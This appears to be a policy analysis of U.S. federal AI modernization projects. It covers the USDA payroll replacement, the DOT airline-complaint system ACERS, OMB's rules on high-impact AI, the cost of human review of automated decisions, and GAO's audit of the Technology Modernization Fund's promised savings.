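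On that timetable, the center would still be planning until about mid-2027. Starting now could be reasonable because USDA had completed a business case for the work by January 2025. But before the new project takes up much of its time, USDA should show that it has filled the programming jobs and documented the old code.

A more encouraging example is the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which announced in April 2026 that it had replaced a COBOL-based payroll system in eight months. HHS analyzed the old rules with the Federal Aviation Administration, then tested the new system from end to end with the Defense Finance and Accounting Service. Tasks that took up to six hours of manual work now take minutes.

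Eight months is impressive, but HHS may have had a smaller job than USDA. The defense agency provides payroll for other departments, and its role in the tests suggests that it may still calculate HHS employees' pay. If so, HHS replaced a system that prepares payroll data, which is easier than replacing one that calculates pay. HHS also had to meet the needs of only one department, whereas the NFC has more than 170 customers. USDA can use the same method, but it shouldn't promise to finish as quickly.

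Even HHS has more work to do. Nextgov's *HHS replaces COBOL-based payroll system* reports that the department planned to invest $16 million to work with HR 2.0. The $16 million may cover much more than payroll, but it is a large sum for one department compared with $52.3 million for all of the NFC's customers.

Canada's replacement for its federal payroll system, Phoenix, went live in 2016 and underpaid, overpaid or failed to pay tens of thousands of public servants. Managers had cut functions and testing to stay on budget and on schedule, and the government had already let go many of the pay advisers who could have fixed the errors by hand. USDA will face the same temptation, because its savings depend on switching off the old system. It should keep that system and its pay specialists until each agency has had several correct paydays in a row, even if that delays the savings by a year.

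## Transportation: sorting airline complaints with AI

The Department of Transportation has already replaced its 1990s complaint system with one that works, a much smaller version of the task the payroll center still faces. Since August 2025, air travelers have filed complaints through the Aviation Complaint, Enforcement, and Reporting System (ACERS). The new $3.8 million project adds AI to sort the complaints, detect duplicates and extract records that the public requests. The fund expects this to free staff for "holding airlines accountable", Will reported. But in January the department proposed relying more on warnings and less on fines, so the extra staff time may not lead to more penalties.

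### How ACERS came about

In 2022 the Department of Transportation received five times as many air travel complaints as in an average year before the pandemic, according to the Technology Modernization Fund's *Protecting aviation consumers and streamlining regulated entity interactions through human-centered design*. Analysts in its Office of Aviation Consumer Protection took over a month to process each complaint by hand and send it to the airline, according to Travel Weekly's *DOT upgrades complaint filing system*.

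The fund awarded the office $8 million for a replacement system in September 2023. While it waited, the office sorted complaints in less detail. The Department of Transportation's *Air Travel Consumer Report* (2024) grouped complaints with inquiries and opinions, and kept the old level of detail only for civil rights complaints, which cover disability and discrimination. The department promised to restore that detail for other complaints once the new system was running.

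ACERS opened on August 1, 2025, almost two years after the award. Airlines now receive complaints in real time, according to the Department of Transportation's *USDOT Modernizes Aviation Consumer Complaint System* (2025). The detailed statistics are also available again, so the project delivered a working system and fulfilled a specific promise, while NewPay, the fund's earlier payroll project, did neither.

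There is less evidence of what passengers gained. Sending complaints electronically almost automatically speeds up delivery, but faster delivery doesn't show whether airlines answer sooner or more helpfully. The department does not seem to have published figures on either. One aim of the project was to publish data faster, but the Department of Transportation's *What's New* page shows that complaint figures for the system's first five months were not published until 2026.

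The Department of Transportation's *Air Travel Consumer Report* (2026) counts 43,184 complaints from January to June. From January to May, the department received about 36,700 submissions, including comments and compliments, 21% more than in the same months of 2024. An easier form probably accounts for some of the increase, so the increase isn't good evidence that airlines got worse.

The new project also overlaps with the old one. When the fund announced the first award, the office's head, Blane Workie, said the system would improve the office's ability to analyze complaints and enforce the law, according to FedScoop's *Tech Modernization Fund awards $9M in air travel, textile industry consumer protection*. The Technology Modernization Fund lists the full $8.04 million as transferred but only $3.2 million as obligated, meaning committed to contracts and other costs. The remaining $4.9 million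 is more than the cost of the whole AI project. The list may be out of date, or the department may need the money for later phases, since the 2025 launch covered only the filing and handling of new complaints. Either way, the fund should explain why it made a separate award for the AI.

### One complaint, from filing to investigation

Suppose an airline bends a wheel on a passenger's wheelchair. In the online form, she chooses a category such as disability, refunds or cancellations, describes what happened and uploads a photograph. According to the Department of Transportation's *Privacy Impact Assessment* (2023), the form feeds directly into ACERS, so no employee has to retype the complaint.

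ACERS then sends the complaint to the airline. The airline should send the department a copy of its reply within 60 days, or 30 days for a civil rights complaint, under handling rules described in Eckert Seamans' *DOT Provides Update on Aviation Complaint, Enforcement, and Reporting System* (2025). The airline doesn't have to grant the passenger's request. The department has warned that it may not respond to every complaint itself, according to Afar's *A Surprise Win for Fliers' Rights Follows a Recent Major Setback*.

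For its monthly report, the department counts the complaint once, under the main reason the passenger gave. Analysts also look for patterns across complaints, which prompt most of the office's investigations. When the office opens an investigation, it usually sends the airline a letter asking for its response. It may then close the case, issue a warning letter or negotiate a consent order, a public settlement that often includes a fine.

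### What the AI adds and what it could get wrong

Passengers already choose a category, so it isn't clear what automatic categorization will add. The AI will most likely read the passenger's description, correct a poor choice and suggest more detailed labels. That would be useful because the monthly report counts only one problem for a passenger with a canceled flight, a lost bag and no refund.

The department may not have many reliably labeled complaints to test the AI on. GAO's *Airline Consumer Protections* (2018) found that 9 of the 15 categories analysts then used had no definitions or examples, so two analysts could label the same complaint differently. The department had fixed this with a training manual by 2020, but by 2024 it had stopped labeling most complaints in detail. The most reliable labels therefore come from a few years dominated by the pandemic, when passengers' problems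 were unusual. Specialists should label a sample of complaints from 2026 to use in testing.

The broken wheelchair is a good test case because the passenger, or the AI, could easily file it under baggage. The airline might then take 60 days to reply instead of 30. Investigators looking for disability violations might miss it, although the maximum fine for damaging a wheelchair is three times the usual $75,000. Misfiling would also distort the statistics. The department received 6,459 baggage complaints and 1,554 disability complaints in the first half of 2026. If only 2% of the baggage complaints were really about wheelchairs, the disability count would be missing about 129 cases, equal to 8% of the reported total.

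Airlines reported mishandling 4,554 wheelchairs and scooters in those six months, almost three times the total number of disability complaints. Most of the owners probably never wrote to the department, but some of those who did may have had their complaints classified as baggage complaints, so this is worth checking. Correcting a suitcase complaint wrongly labeled as a disability case takes an analyst only a few minutes, so the AI should flag any complaint that might involve a mobility device.

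Better labels will also make trends harder to read at first. If the AI moves 129 complaints from baggage to disability, it will look as if airlines started treating disabled passengers worse. The department should publish the passengers' categories and the AI's side by side for at least a year.

Duplicate detection is useful when a passenger files the same complaint twice. It is riskier when 40 people on one canceled flight complain in similar words, perhaps using a consumer group's template. If the software merged their complaints, 39 people might never get a reply. Merging would also hide the pattern, and the office generally takes enforcement action only when it sees one. The theoretical maximum fine would fall from $3 million to $75,000, because the law sets fines per violation. ACERS should link similar complaints without merging them, and treat two as duplicates only if the passenger,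 flight and problem all match.

The third use of AI is to help answer requests under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone ask for federal records. A reporter might request every complaint about damaged wheelchairs on one airline. Staff have to find the complaints and remove personal details before releasing them. ACERS already flags possible personal data such as credit card numbers. AI could find relevant complaints that never use the word "wheelchair" and flag a sentence about a child's seizures that a search for card numbers would miss. If it misses that sentence and the document is released, the department can't take it back. The fund promises that a person will review each automated decision.

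### What "up to 80% faster" leaves open

The fund's forecasts of "up to" 80% for trends and "up to" 75% for records requests are best cases. The forecast for trends would still be correct if one trend out of 20 were found 80% faster and the other 19 took as long as before.

The phrase "80% faster" is also ambiguous. If analysts now need ten days to spot a trend, cutting the time by 80% would reduce that to two days, but increasing the speed by 80% would reduce it only to about five and a half.

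The baseline matters even more because, as with USDA's platform, the fund may have credited the AI with time that an earlier change had already saved, in this case the launch of ACERS. A fair baseline would be the median time analysts took to notice a trend in the first half of 2026, before the AI project.

The department could measure how early the AI flags problems by feeding it old complaints in the order they arrived and recording when it flagged a known problem. A rise in wheelchair damage at one airport would be a better test than the Southwest Airlines breakdown of December 2022, which was widely reported and would be too easy. Staff would also have to count false alarms, because a system could flag every problem early just by flagging everything.

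For records requests, the time saved depends on how much of the wait is spent finding and extracting records. If a request takes 40 working days and extraction takes 10 of them, even instant extraction would cut the total by only 25%. A 75% cut would be possible only if extraction took at least 30 of the 40 days.

Much of the wait may be time spent in line. The Department of Transportation's *2026 Chief FOIA Officer Report* (2026) says the department received 20,475 requests in fiscal 2025 and processed 16,941. Its backlog grew by 40% to 11,250, while its full-time records staff fell from 65 to 58. The Office of the Secretary, which includes the airline consumer office, received 2,299 requests, only some of which would have concerned complaints. The AI could therefore help those requesters a lot but barely reduce the department's backlog.

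### Warnings before fines

Finding a problem sooner makes airlines more accountable only if the department then acts on it. In January 2026, the department proposed in its *Notice Regarding Investigatory and Enforcement Policies and Procedures* (2026) that the office first try to resolve a violation with a warning letter. The office would consider stronger action for "widespread, systemic, egregious, or intentional violations", and an airline that reported itself would have a good chance of avoiding a fine. The 2023 notice of the same title, which this policy would replace, includes a promise to "vigorously enforce the law".

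The department argues that helping airlines comply prevents violations and is "more effective and efficient" than punishing them afterwards. It also wants every fine to have a clear basis in law, following a February 2025 executive order. The argument for prevention has some merit, because fines go to the Treasury and do nothing directly for the affected passenger. Warnings are not new. For investigations it opened in 2017, the department issued 58 warning letters and 13 consent orders, according to GAO.

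Consumer advocates think airlines will take the rules less seriously. In the Elliott Report's *A stunning reversal for airline consumer rights*, Christopher Elliott, who runs a nonprofit that helps travelers with complaints, compares the policy to police no longer enforcing speed limits. He also points out that federal law leaves enforcement to the transportation secretary and that courts have turned away passengers who sued. Passengers therefore have few other options if the department doesn't penalize an airline.

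The objection is strongest for repeat violations. A first warning can work if the airline expects a fine the next time. The department could use the AI to test its theory that warnings work, by checking whether complaints about the same problem fall after one. It could then fine the airlines that ignored the warning.

The proposal does not appear to have been finalized as of December 5, 2026. *The rest of the world is protecting air travelers* (Elliott, 2026) says the department "adopted" it, but links to the January notice, which asked for comments by February 5.

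The department may already be following it in practice. By August, it had not fined any airline for a consumer violation in 2026, according to an advocate's count in the Elliott Report, though it may have issued fines since. By contrast, the department reported more than $166 million in penalties for the period from early 2021 to September 2024, although one $140 million case against Southwest seems to account for most of that total.

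Elliott also says the department has "forgiven" nearly $28 million in older fines since December 2025. The word fits Southwest's fine better than American Airlines'. Southwest got an $11 million credit for improvements it had already made, which can't encourage it to do anything new. American no longer owes the Treasury $16.7 million, but it has to spend $16.8 million on helping passengers with disabilities. Department officials argue that passengers benefit more directly this way, which is reasonable if American would not have bought the same equipment anyway.

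The department still received 6,803 complaints in June, including 1,882 about refunds, the largest category. It says it will enforce every protection that Congress requires, including refunds for canceled flights. But it has paused enforcement for some renumbered flights that still operate without a significant change or delay, so sorting complaints faster with AI won't get those passengers refunds through enforcement.

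Automation would also save only a modest amount of staff time. If sorting takes three minutes per complaint, automating all of it would free about 4,300 hours a year, or roughly two full-time jobs. Two more people could make a difference in a small office, but investigations are slow for other reasons. After GAO's review, the office set a goal of deciding within a year what action to take in 75% of its investigations, so spotting a trend eight days sooner would save little time.

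Answering records requests faster may do more for accountability than sorting complaints faster. In the January notice, the department says it publishes all its settlements but makes no such promise about warning letters. If warnings replace fines, reporters and passenger groups will have to file records requests to find out which airlines were warned. The Elliott Report proposes a yearly scorecard of complaints, cases opened, cases dismissed and penalties. The department could add warning letters to that scorecard and publish it from ACERS without waiting for records requests.

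## Can a person review every automated decision?

The fund promises that a person will review each automated decision in the airline complaint system and each one made by State's agents. For State, it also promises that "minimum risk management practices will be followed", Will reported. Will mentions neither promise in describing Agriculture's two projects, though the environmental platform could affect wetlands and the payroll system pays 590,000 people.

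The promise of human review leaves unclear which decisions a person must check and when. At the rate of early 2026, Transportation receives about 86,000 complaints a year. If the AI categorizes each one and checks it for duplicates, it makes more than 170,000 decisions. Most of the duplicate checks will find nothing, and an employee may or may not have to confirm those tens of thousands of results. Timing matters because a supervisor can prevent a mistake by reviewing a leave slip before it takes effect, but can only correct it after reading a log at the end of the week.

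### What the White House requires

OMB Director Russell Vought's 2025 memo, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21), set the rules for federal agencies' own use of AI. Its strictest requirements apply only to "high-impact" AI. AI is high-impact if its output is a "principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on something OMB lists, such as civil rights, privacy, access to credit or employment, health and safety, or sensitive government information.

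OMB also presumes 15 kinds of use to be high-impact, such as deciding on loan applications or determining federal employees' pay. An agency can conclude that its system doesn't meet the definition, but an official must explain why in writing to the agency's chief AI officer, and the agency must publish a summary.

High-impact AI has to follow seven minimum practices. The right-hand column applies them to a help-desk agent as an illustration:

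| Minimum practice | What it could mean for a help-desk agent |
|---|---|
| Testing before use | Run the agent on closed tickets and plan for the errors it makes |
| Impact assessment | Compare it with the current process, have someone who didn't build it review the assessment, and have an official sign for the risk |
| Monitoring | Look for new errors, especially after the model or a connected system changes |
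| Training | Teach the staff about this agent, in addition to AI in general |
| Human oversight | Let a person intervene, and add a fail-safe where practical |
| Remedies and appeals | Give an employee harmed by a decision a timely review by a person |
| Feedback | Let users report problems, and act on the reports |

None of the seven requires a person to check every decision. OMB asks for oversight "suitable" to the use, and gives the example of a safety mechanism that has to act immediately and can't practically wait for approval. The fund has therefore promised more than OMB requires on this point.

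Checking each case can't replace the other practices. An employee who approves one ticket at a time is unlikely to notice that the agent fails more often for staff at small embassies. Testing and monitoring across thousands of tickets could reveal that pattern.

One of the rules' two large exceptions is for pilot programs. They don't have to follow the minimum practices if they are limited in scale and duration, the chief AI officer has approved them, and the agency still applies the practices where practicable. Many of the agents that State Department employees build could qualify at first because each would be small, but it would be hard to call hundreds of them together a limited pilot.

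The chief AI officer can also waive a practice for a particular system if following it would increase the overall risk or create an "unacceptable impediment" to critical operations. The officer must give written reasons, report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and renew it every year. But the officer's job is to promote AI within the agency, so it would be better if someone else also had to approve each waiver.

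*Who Governs Government AI?* (Langevin, 2026) compares M-25-21 with the Biden administration memo it replaced. Langevin lists the pilot exemption as new and notes that agencies no longer have to give the public plain-language notice of such systems or let people opt out. Some chief AI officers have their own expert staff, while others are only acting in the role or have unrelated duties as well. Two agencies could therefore follow the same memo and give the public quite different protection.

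M-25-21 still appears to be in force. The White House list of OMB memos showed no replacement as of early July 2026, and an inspector general was still applying OMB's AI requirements in September. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), a separate memo, is meant to keep ideological bias out of the answers given by language models that agencies buy. It matters for State's choice of model but doesn't settle who checks the agents' work.

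### When review becomes a reason for fewer safeguards

Under OMB's memo, AI can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees the decision. Oversight can still affect the classification, because an agency may argue that the person's judgment, not the AI's output, was the principal basis for the decision.

OPM made that argument about hiring in August 2026. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026) reports that OPM told agencies AI output is generally not a principal basis for a decision if an official "independently reviews supporting data", evaluates the reasoning and adopts the result. OPM added that oversight alone doesn't exempt a system. The exemption depends on whether the official's review gives the decision its own justification.

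Quinn Anex-Ries, a policy analyst at the Center for Democracy & Technology, considers the guidance generally positive but worries about this part. A tool that summarizes and recommends job candidates could strongly influence who gets hired without having to follow the minimum practices. Anex-Ries also told FedScoop that several agencies used similar logic in their latest AI inventories, the public lists of how they use AI.

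OPM is right that an official who works through the evidence is making a real decision, but that work takes time. An official who approves an AI recommendation in 30 seconds has not independently reviewed the data, so the recommendation is still the principal basis for the decision. An agency that claims time savings from quick approvals should not also claim the legal benefits of thorough review for the same system.

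If other agencies extend OPM's reasoning beyond hiring, they could cite a promise to review every decision as a reason to skip testing, impact assessments and monitoring. State avoids this problem if it keeps both of its promises. For Transportation, Will reported only the promise of review.

The Small Business Administration ran a pilot that could flag pandemic loans as fraudulent. Its managers told the agency's inspector general that the pilot was not high-impact, but the inspector general believed it was, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). The pilot was also missing from the agency's AI inventory, so outsiders would have had little chance to question the classification without the inspector general's review.

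### Would the four projects count as high-impact?

If an AI model calculates the pay, payroll is the easiest to classify, because OMB presumes that AI used to determine federal pay is high-impact. A program that follows fixed rules doesn't count as AI under the memo, and the requirements apply only to the parts of a system that use AI. The NFC could therefore keep the pay calculation outside the high-impact rules by using conventional software, which would also be safer. An AI that held back suspicious paychecks would be different, because a late paycheck can make an employee miss a rent payment.

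The environmental platform is harder to classify. The Biden-era definition covered AI that could significantly affect the environment, according to Langevin, but the current list doesn't mention the environment. A drained wetland would make the system high-impact only if it also affected something on the list, such as human health through drinking water.

However, a farmer's access to credit is on the list, so the system could qualify if the AI sends a loan application to a slower review and the farmer misses a planting season. The federal rules may therefore protect the farmer from a wrongful delay better than they protect the wetland from a wrongful clearance. USDA should follow the minimum practices for both kinds of error even if OMB doesn't require it.

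Sorting complaints about lost suitcases is probably not high-impact. But the Technology Modernization Fund lists non-discrimination rules among those the complaint system helps enforce, so misfiling a disability complaint could affect someone's civil rights. Extracting public records also affects privacy if staff rely on the AI to find personal details before releasing a document. The Department of Transportation could reasonably treat civil rights complaints and records requests as high-impact and the rest as routine.

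State's project can't have a single classification because employees could build agents for very different tasks. An agent that unlocks accounts is unlikely to be high-impact, while one that ranks candidates for promotion or assesses the risk of visa applicants would fall under OMB's presumed high-impact categories. State needs to classify each agent before anyone uses it, and again when somebody gives it a new task. For example, a help-desk agent moves into one of the presumed categories when it starts handling requests for disability accommodations, even if its software hardly changes.

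In its July call, the Technology Modernization Fund asked for projects that put generative AI into isolated or "low-risk" workflows. The fund may have considered the complaint system low-risk, but OMB classifies AI by what it does and whom it affects, regardless of how the fund described the project.

The agencies should eventually answer this question in their AI inventories. They had to publish the last round by January 2026, about six months before State's project started and well before the fund announced the other three, so that round was too early to include the answers. OMB encourages agencies to update their inventories during the year, and all three departments should add these projects before the AI starts handling real cases.

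### The arithmetic of checking

Suppose an employee needs 10 minutes to do a task by hand and *r* minutes to check the AI's version. The saving is 10 − *r* minutes per case. Over 100,000 cases, which would take 16,667 hours by hand, the result is:

| Time to check one case (*r*) | Saving per case | Total saving | Share of the original work saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 9 minutes | 15,000 hours | 90% |
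| 5 minutes | 5 minutes | 8,333 hours | 50% |
| 9 minutes | 1 minute | 1,667 hours | 10% |

These figures hold only if the AI is always right. If it gets 5% of cases wrong and the employee redoes each of those from scratch, the average saving falls by another half a minute per case. That hardly matters at *r* = 1, but at *r* = 9 it halves the total saving, to 833 hours.

Every minute that managers take off the review adds 1,667 hours to the savings. A monthly report shows them those hours but not the errors that a shorter review misses. A department that has promised the fund a certain number of hours will feel pressure to shorten the review, and a daily quota of cases would be enough to do that without anyone telling the staff to be less careful.

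Shorter reviews are sometimes the right choice. Suppose the AI makes 4,000 mistakes in the 100,000 cases, and that a five-minute check catches 90% of them while a one-minute check catches 50%. The shorter check saves another 6,667 hours but lets through 1,600 more mistakes, so it saves about four hours for each additional mistake. That makes it the better choice if a typical mistake takes ten minutes to fix later, as a mislabeled suitcase complaint might, but saving four hours of staff time doesn't justify releasing a child's medical details to the public.

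The share of time spent on checking also depends on the task. Sorting a complaint might take three minutes, most of them spent reading it. To check the AI's choice of category, a reviewer has to read the same complaint, which could take nearly as long. If each check takes two minutes, the yearly saving at Transportation falls from about 4,300 hours to 1,400. Reading only the AI's summary would be faster, but the reviewer would miss whatever it left out.

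Environmental reviews may have more room for checking. In the earlier example, USDA handles 450,000 applications a year and four hours are saved on each. A 15-minute check of every application would take 112,500 hours, about 6% of the promised saving. USDA would still need the equivalent of 54 full-time employees to do the checking, and it would have trouble finding them if much of the saved time belonged to farmers and consultants rather than its own staff.

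### How many mistakes would reviewers catch?

The 90% and 50% in the example are assumptions, and the value of human review depends heavily on the real figures. The fund's announcement gives hours and percentages for speed, but Will's report includes no error rate for any of the AI systems and no estimate of how many errors reviewers will catch.

Reviewing gets harder in one respect as the AI improves. A reviewer stays alert when one result in four is wrong, but when only one in 200 is wrong, they may approve results for most of a day without finding an error and gradually stop looking. Psychologists call the tendency to trust an automated system too readily *automation bias*. It is a particular danger with generative AI because, as PNNL's drafting test suggested, a wrong answer can read as smoothly as a correct one.

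Some errors also don't show in the result, such as a cable left out of a policy brief. OMB's memo describes a similar risk when AI "silently declines to take an action". If State counts only an agent's actions as decisions, its reviewers could check every decision and still miss this kind of error.

Agencies could measure all this fairly cheaply by adding known mistakes to reviewers' normal work and counting how many they catch. If reviewers caught 160 of 200 planted mistakes, the agency could estimate their catch rate at 80%, give or take about six percentage points. It should repeat the test after a few months, when the novelty has worn off. The planted mistakes should be ones the AI has actually made, because catching an obvious error, such as a wheelchair complaint labeled "fares", would prove very little.

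It would also help to hide the AI's answer in some cases and have the employee decide first. If employees choose the disability category for 50 complaints on their own but for only 30 in a similar set after seeing the AI's suggestions, the suggestions are probably influencing them too much.

An AI policy dated August 26 from the U.S. Department of Transportation (2026) could make such tests harder. It requires the department's systems to delete generative AI prompts and outputs after seven days, unless they are official records that staff have to save elsewhere. If the complaint system kept only the final category, nobody could later tell how often the employee had corrected the AI. The department should save the AI's suggestion, the employee's decision and the time between them. The times would show whether an employee was approving suggestions too quickly to review them, such as 300 in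 10 minutes.

The same policy requires a qualified employee to review and validate AI results used in a "final DOT action document". A warning letter to an airline would presumably count, but the category assigned to an incoming complaint probably would not. For sorting complaints, the fund's promise may therefore be stricter than the department's own rule, and the department would need to write that promise into the complaint system's instructions.

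### The October dispute

On October 21, three weeks after the fund announced the projects, a Department of Agriculture official told a conference that keeping a human in the loop, with a person always checking the AI, was "untenable" because of cuts to staff and contract support. The official, IT program manager and security lead Rudolf Rojas, wanted AI tools to do the work "and then report back to us", according to *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts* (Will, 2026).

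Rojas proposed giving AI agents "minimal privileges, minimal role", meaning access only to the data and functions they need. An agency would let them work without a person only after it had analyzed its networks, set up a strong risk management framework and separated sensitive systems from outside traffic. It would then monitor the tools and networks continuously. Rojas also called for AI regulation, citing railroads and nuclear energy as industries where regulation had worked.

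The best argument for limiting an agent's access is that the limit works even when everybody is busy. If an agent can't change bank details, it doesn't matter whether a tired reviewer would have noticed the change. An agency that promises human review without enough people to do it may end up with employees who click "approve" all day. That could be worse than no review, because everyone else assumes somebody is checking.

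But minimal privileges and network monitoring are mainly security measures. They can limit the damage from an agent that a hacker has hijacked, or one that tries to open files it doesn't need. They do much less about mistakes in the agent's normal work. An AI that fast-tracks an application for a farm well needs permission only to label it, and a wrong label would look normal to someone monitoring the network. Rojas was speaking about AI in government generally, not about the environmental platform or the payroll system, and neither project should rely on this approach alone.

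Ajay Phogat, a senior adviser to the chief information officer at Customs and Border Protection, supported keeping humans in the loop. He warned that AI could make established security protections "meaningless" and compared using it to giving a child a gun, because the adult is "still responsible for the consequences". His remarks support holding people accountable for what AI does, but they don't show that reviewers catch mistakes.

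Accountability is still a good reason to keep human reviewers. Someone who loses a loan or a paycheck should be able to reach an official who knows the case and can correct the decision. A reviewer may also recognize a problem the system's designers never thought of. If staff cuts remove reviewers, agencies may lose the people who know how to do the work when the AI fails.

The two officials disagree less than the headline suggests. Phogat's point about responsibility doesn't require a person to check every routine result, and Rojas wants people to receive the agents' reports and monitor the systems. Other agencies at the conference described similar controls. Bill Watkins, an IT director at the National Nuclear Security Administration, told Will that the agency allows only specific models and monitors them continuously. Agencies have limited time for review, so they need to decide where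 to use it.

### Every case, a sample or the risky cases

An agency can check every case, a random sample or only the cases most likely to cause harm. The table uses the earlier example of 100,000 cases with 4,000 mistakes, five minutes per check and reviewers who catch 90% of the mistakes they see. It also assumes the agency can identify a riskier 10% of cases that contain 60% of the mistakes.

| Approach | Review time | Mistakes caught | Mistakes left |
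|---|---|---|---|
| Every case | 8,333 hours | 3,600 | 400 |
| Riskiest 10% | 833 hours | 2,160 | 1,840 |
| Random 2% | 167 hours | 72 | 3,928 |
| Riskiest 10%, plus 2% of the rest | 983 hours | 2,189 | 1,811 |

Checking every case catches the most mistakes, but it takes ten times as long as checking the riskiest 10%. Reviewers are also most likely to lose concentration when they check everything, so the 90% figure may be too optimistic for this approach.

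A random sample is meant to show how often the AI is wrong and whether its error rate is rising, though it catches very few mistakes itself. It can also reveal that the agency has misjudged which cases are risky. In the last row, the sample adds only 150 hours and would uncover about 29 mistakes among cases the agency had considered safe. If most of those mistakes concerned wheelchairs, Transportation would know to send every complaint that mentions a wheelchair to a person.

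The combination in the last row is the best default for reversible decisions, such as complaint categories and most help-desk requests. A person should still check every case before an action that can't be undone, such as releasing personal records, clearing a logging project or letting an agent delete records. Reviewing all routine work also makes sense at first, because the agency doesn't yet know which cases are risky. It could check fewer cases once planted mistakes and random samples show that this is safe, and check more again whenever the underlying model changes.

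For State and Transportation, that would eventually mean breaking the promise to review every automated decision, at least as the fund has worded it. The agencies should say so openly and publish the error rates that justify the change, rather than keep the promise in name only by quietly reducing the review to a click.

The NFC could not keep the promise of having a person review every automated decision. Spending one minute on each of 590,000 paychecks would take 9,833 hours, or two weeks of full-time work for 123 employees. Payroll specialists can review the rules, test results and unusual cases, but the software has to calculate ordinary paychecks correctly without their review.

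## Whether the promised savings are likely to appear

The payroll replacement is the only one of the four projects with a promise to save taxpayers money, and the amount is given only as "millions". The promised benefit is saved staff hours for State and the environmental platform, and speed for Transportation. The agencies have to repay the fund in dollars, so it matters how many of the saved hours will lead to lower spending. The fund's earlier projects suggest that financial savings will take longer to appear than saved hours, and that some will never appear.

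### Three kinds of saving

OMB defines *cost savings* as a fall in actual spending below the level projected for the same objective. *Cost avoidance* is an action taken now that lowers future costs. OMB's example, which GAO quotes, is an engineering improvement that reduces maintenance costs by making equipment break down less often. *Time savings* are staff hours that a project frees up, and an agency can put a dollar value on them even if its spending doesn't fall.

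Suppose a help desk employs ten people at $100,000 each, and an AI agent that costs $50,000 a year does a fifth of their work. The agent frees 4,160 hours a year, worth $200,000. If all ten people stay, the department's employees get help sooner, but the desk's costs rise from $1 million to $1.05 million. If two people retire and the department doesn't replace them, costs fall to $850,000, a saving of $150,000.

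OMB's definition of cost savings compares spending with a projection rather than with the previous year's spending. If the help desk projected that it would need 12 people next year and then managed with 10, it could report cost savings even though its payroll never fell. A higher projection increases the reported savings, so an auditor needs to see the projection as well as the spending.

Repaid money lets the fund lend to other agencies, but saved staff time doesn't replenish it. An agency whose savings fail to appear still owes the money, so the risk to the fund is fairly small. The agency, however, may have to cut another program to repay the fund for a project that was meant to free up money.

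### What the auditors counted

GAO must report on the fund's savings every two years. For its July 2026 audit, it asked agencies for their savings estimates and any documents showing their actual savings by June 2025. It compared these with the fund's own data and asked about differences. The numbers still come from the agencies, but GAO considered them reliable enough to report.

By June 2025 the fund had invested $1.03 billion in 68 unclassified projects, plus $52 million in classified ones that GAO did not examine. Agencies expected 24 of the 68 to save about $1.06 billion in total, but had saved only $13.5 million, or 1.3% of that. They expected no cost savings from another 37, which had other aims, such as better security, and had canceled the remaining seven. AmeriCorps later told GAO that it had ended another project, a $14 million grants system, in December 2025 without saving anything.

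In December 2023, GAO reported that eight projects had realized savings of $14.8 million. The total in the new audit, more than two years later, is lower even though it includes 11 projects. Savings already realized shouldn't shrink, so agencies may have withdrawn or recalculated earlier claims. This is another reason to treat savings figures as estimates even after an agency calls them realized.

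More than half of the expected savings come from one project. The Department of Agriculture expects its $64 million network modernization to save $579 million by the end of fiscal 2031. The project had saved $4 million by June 2025, so it would have to save an average of about $92 million a year after that to reach the target.

Two agencies have also cut large savings estimates. The Department of Veterans Affairs expected a $10.6 million project on veterans' digital identity to save $210 million. In June 2026 it cut the estimate to $35 million because it was still paying for identity verification licenses that it had left out of the original calculation. The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) no longer expects to save any of the $48 million it had promised from replacing a mainframe. These two revisions reduce the fund's expected savings to about $836 million. Excluding Agriculture's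 network, expected savings are about 27 cents for each dollar the fund invested.

The smaller identity project would still save more than three times what it cost, so it may well have been a good investment. But a board choosing between proposals would have compared it with others using a figure six times too high. The error was simply to count the savings from the new system and forget a bill for the old one.

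### Six projects that GAO could judge

GAO could compare promised savings with actual savings for only six completed projects. It considered a target met if the project saved at least 90% of what it had promised. For a project whose savings were still coming in, GAO applied the same test to the first full fiscal year after completion.

| Project | TMF investment | Expected savings | Realized savings | Result |
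|---|---|---|---|---|
| HUD: mainframe migration | $13.9 million | $48.2 million | None | Not on track |
| Labor: certificate processing | $3.5 million | $6.5 million | $1.6 million so far | On track |
| Agriculture: specialty crops system | $8.0 million | $5.2 million | $3.6 million | Missed |
| GSA: application modernization | $7.3 million | $1.3 million | $0.6 million | Missed |
| Agriculture: infrastructure and cloud | $0.2 million | $0.9 million | $0.6 million | Missed |
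| U.S. Agency for International Development (USAID): network security | $5.7 million | $0.14 million | $0.14 million | Met |

Six projects are too few to give a reliable success rate. If the Labor project reaches its full target, the six will have saved about $11.4 million, or 18% of the promised savings. Most of the shortfall comes from the failure of HUD's project. The other five would together reach about 81% of their promised savings, so the typical shortfall was modest.

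Whether a project met its target also doesn't show whether it saved more than it cost. USAID's project met its target but saved about two cents for each dollar invested, because its purpose was security. Agriculture's small cloud project missed its target but saved more than twice what it cost.

HUD's project is the most useful warning for the payroll center because both involve moving off an old mainframe. HUD started in 2018 and expected to save $48 million by fiscal 2029. It left the mainframe and its annual costs fell, but moving to the cloud and the transition both cost more than planned. In March 2026, officials told GAO that the project had not saved any money compared with the costs before it began and never would.

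A payroll replacement could also fall short of its promised savings, even if the software works perfectly. If the new system costs $10 million a year less to run than the old mainframe, the savings would cover the $52.3 million award in a little over five years. But each extra year of keeping the mainframe, at about $22 million, would cancel more than two years of savings.

The two other Agriculture projects lost savings for more ordinary reasons. The department dropped some functions from the specialty crops system, and the cloud project's savings came early and then stopped. GSA also reduced the scope of its project. Cutting scope can be a sensible way to finish a difficult system, but the agency should lower the savings estimate the same day, before anyone budgets around it.

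### Are most of the savings simply not due yet?

GAO reasonably calls the low figure of $13.5 million in savings so far "not unexpected", because 21 of the 24 projects, with 98.3% of the expected savings, plan to finish achieving them in fiscal 2027 or later. Twelve of those projects, with $763 million in expected savings, will not finish until 2030 or later.

That explains a lot, but only eight projects, with about $129 million in expected savings, planned to *begin* saving in fiscal 2026 or later. The other 16, with about $930 million, were due to start by the end of fiscal 2025. Thirteen projects had saved nothing by June 2025, so at least five, almost certainly including HUD's, were late or had only three months left to start on time.

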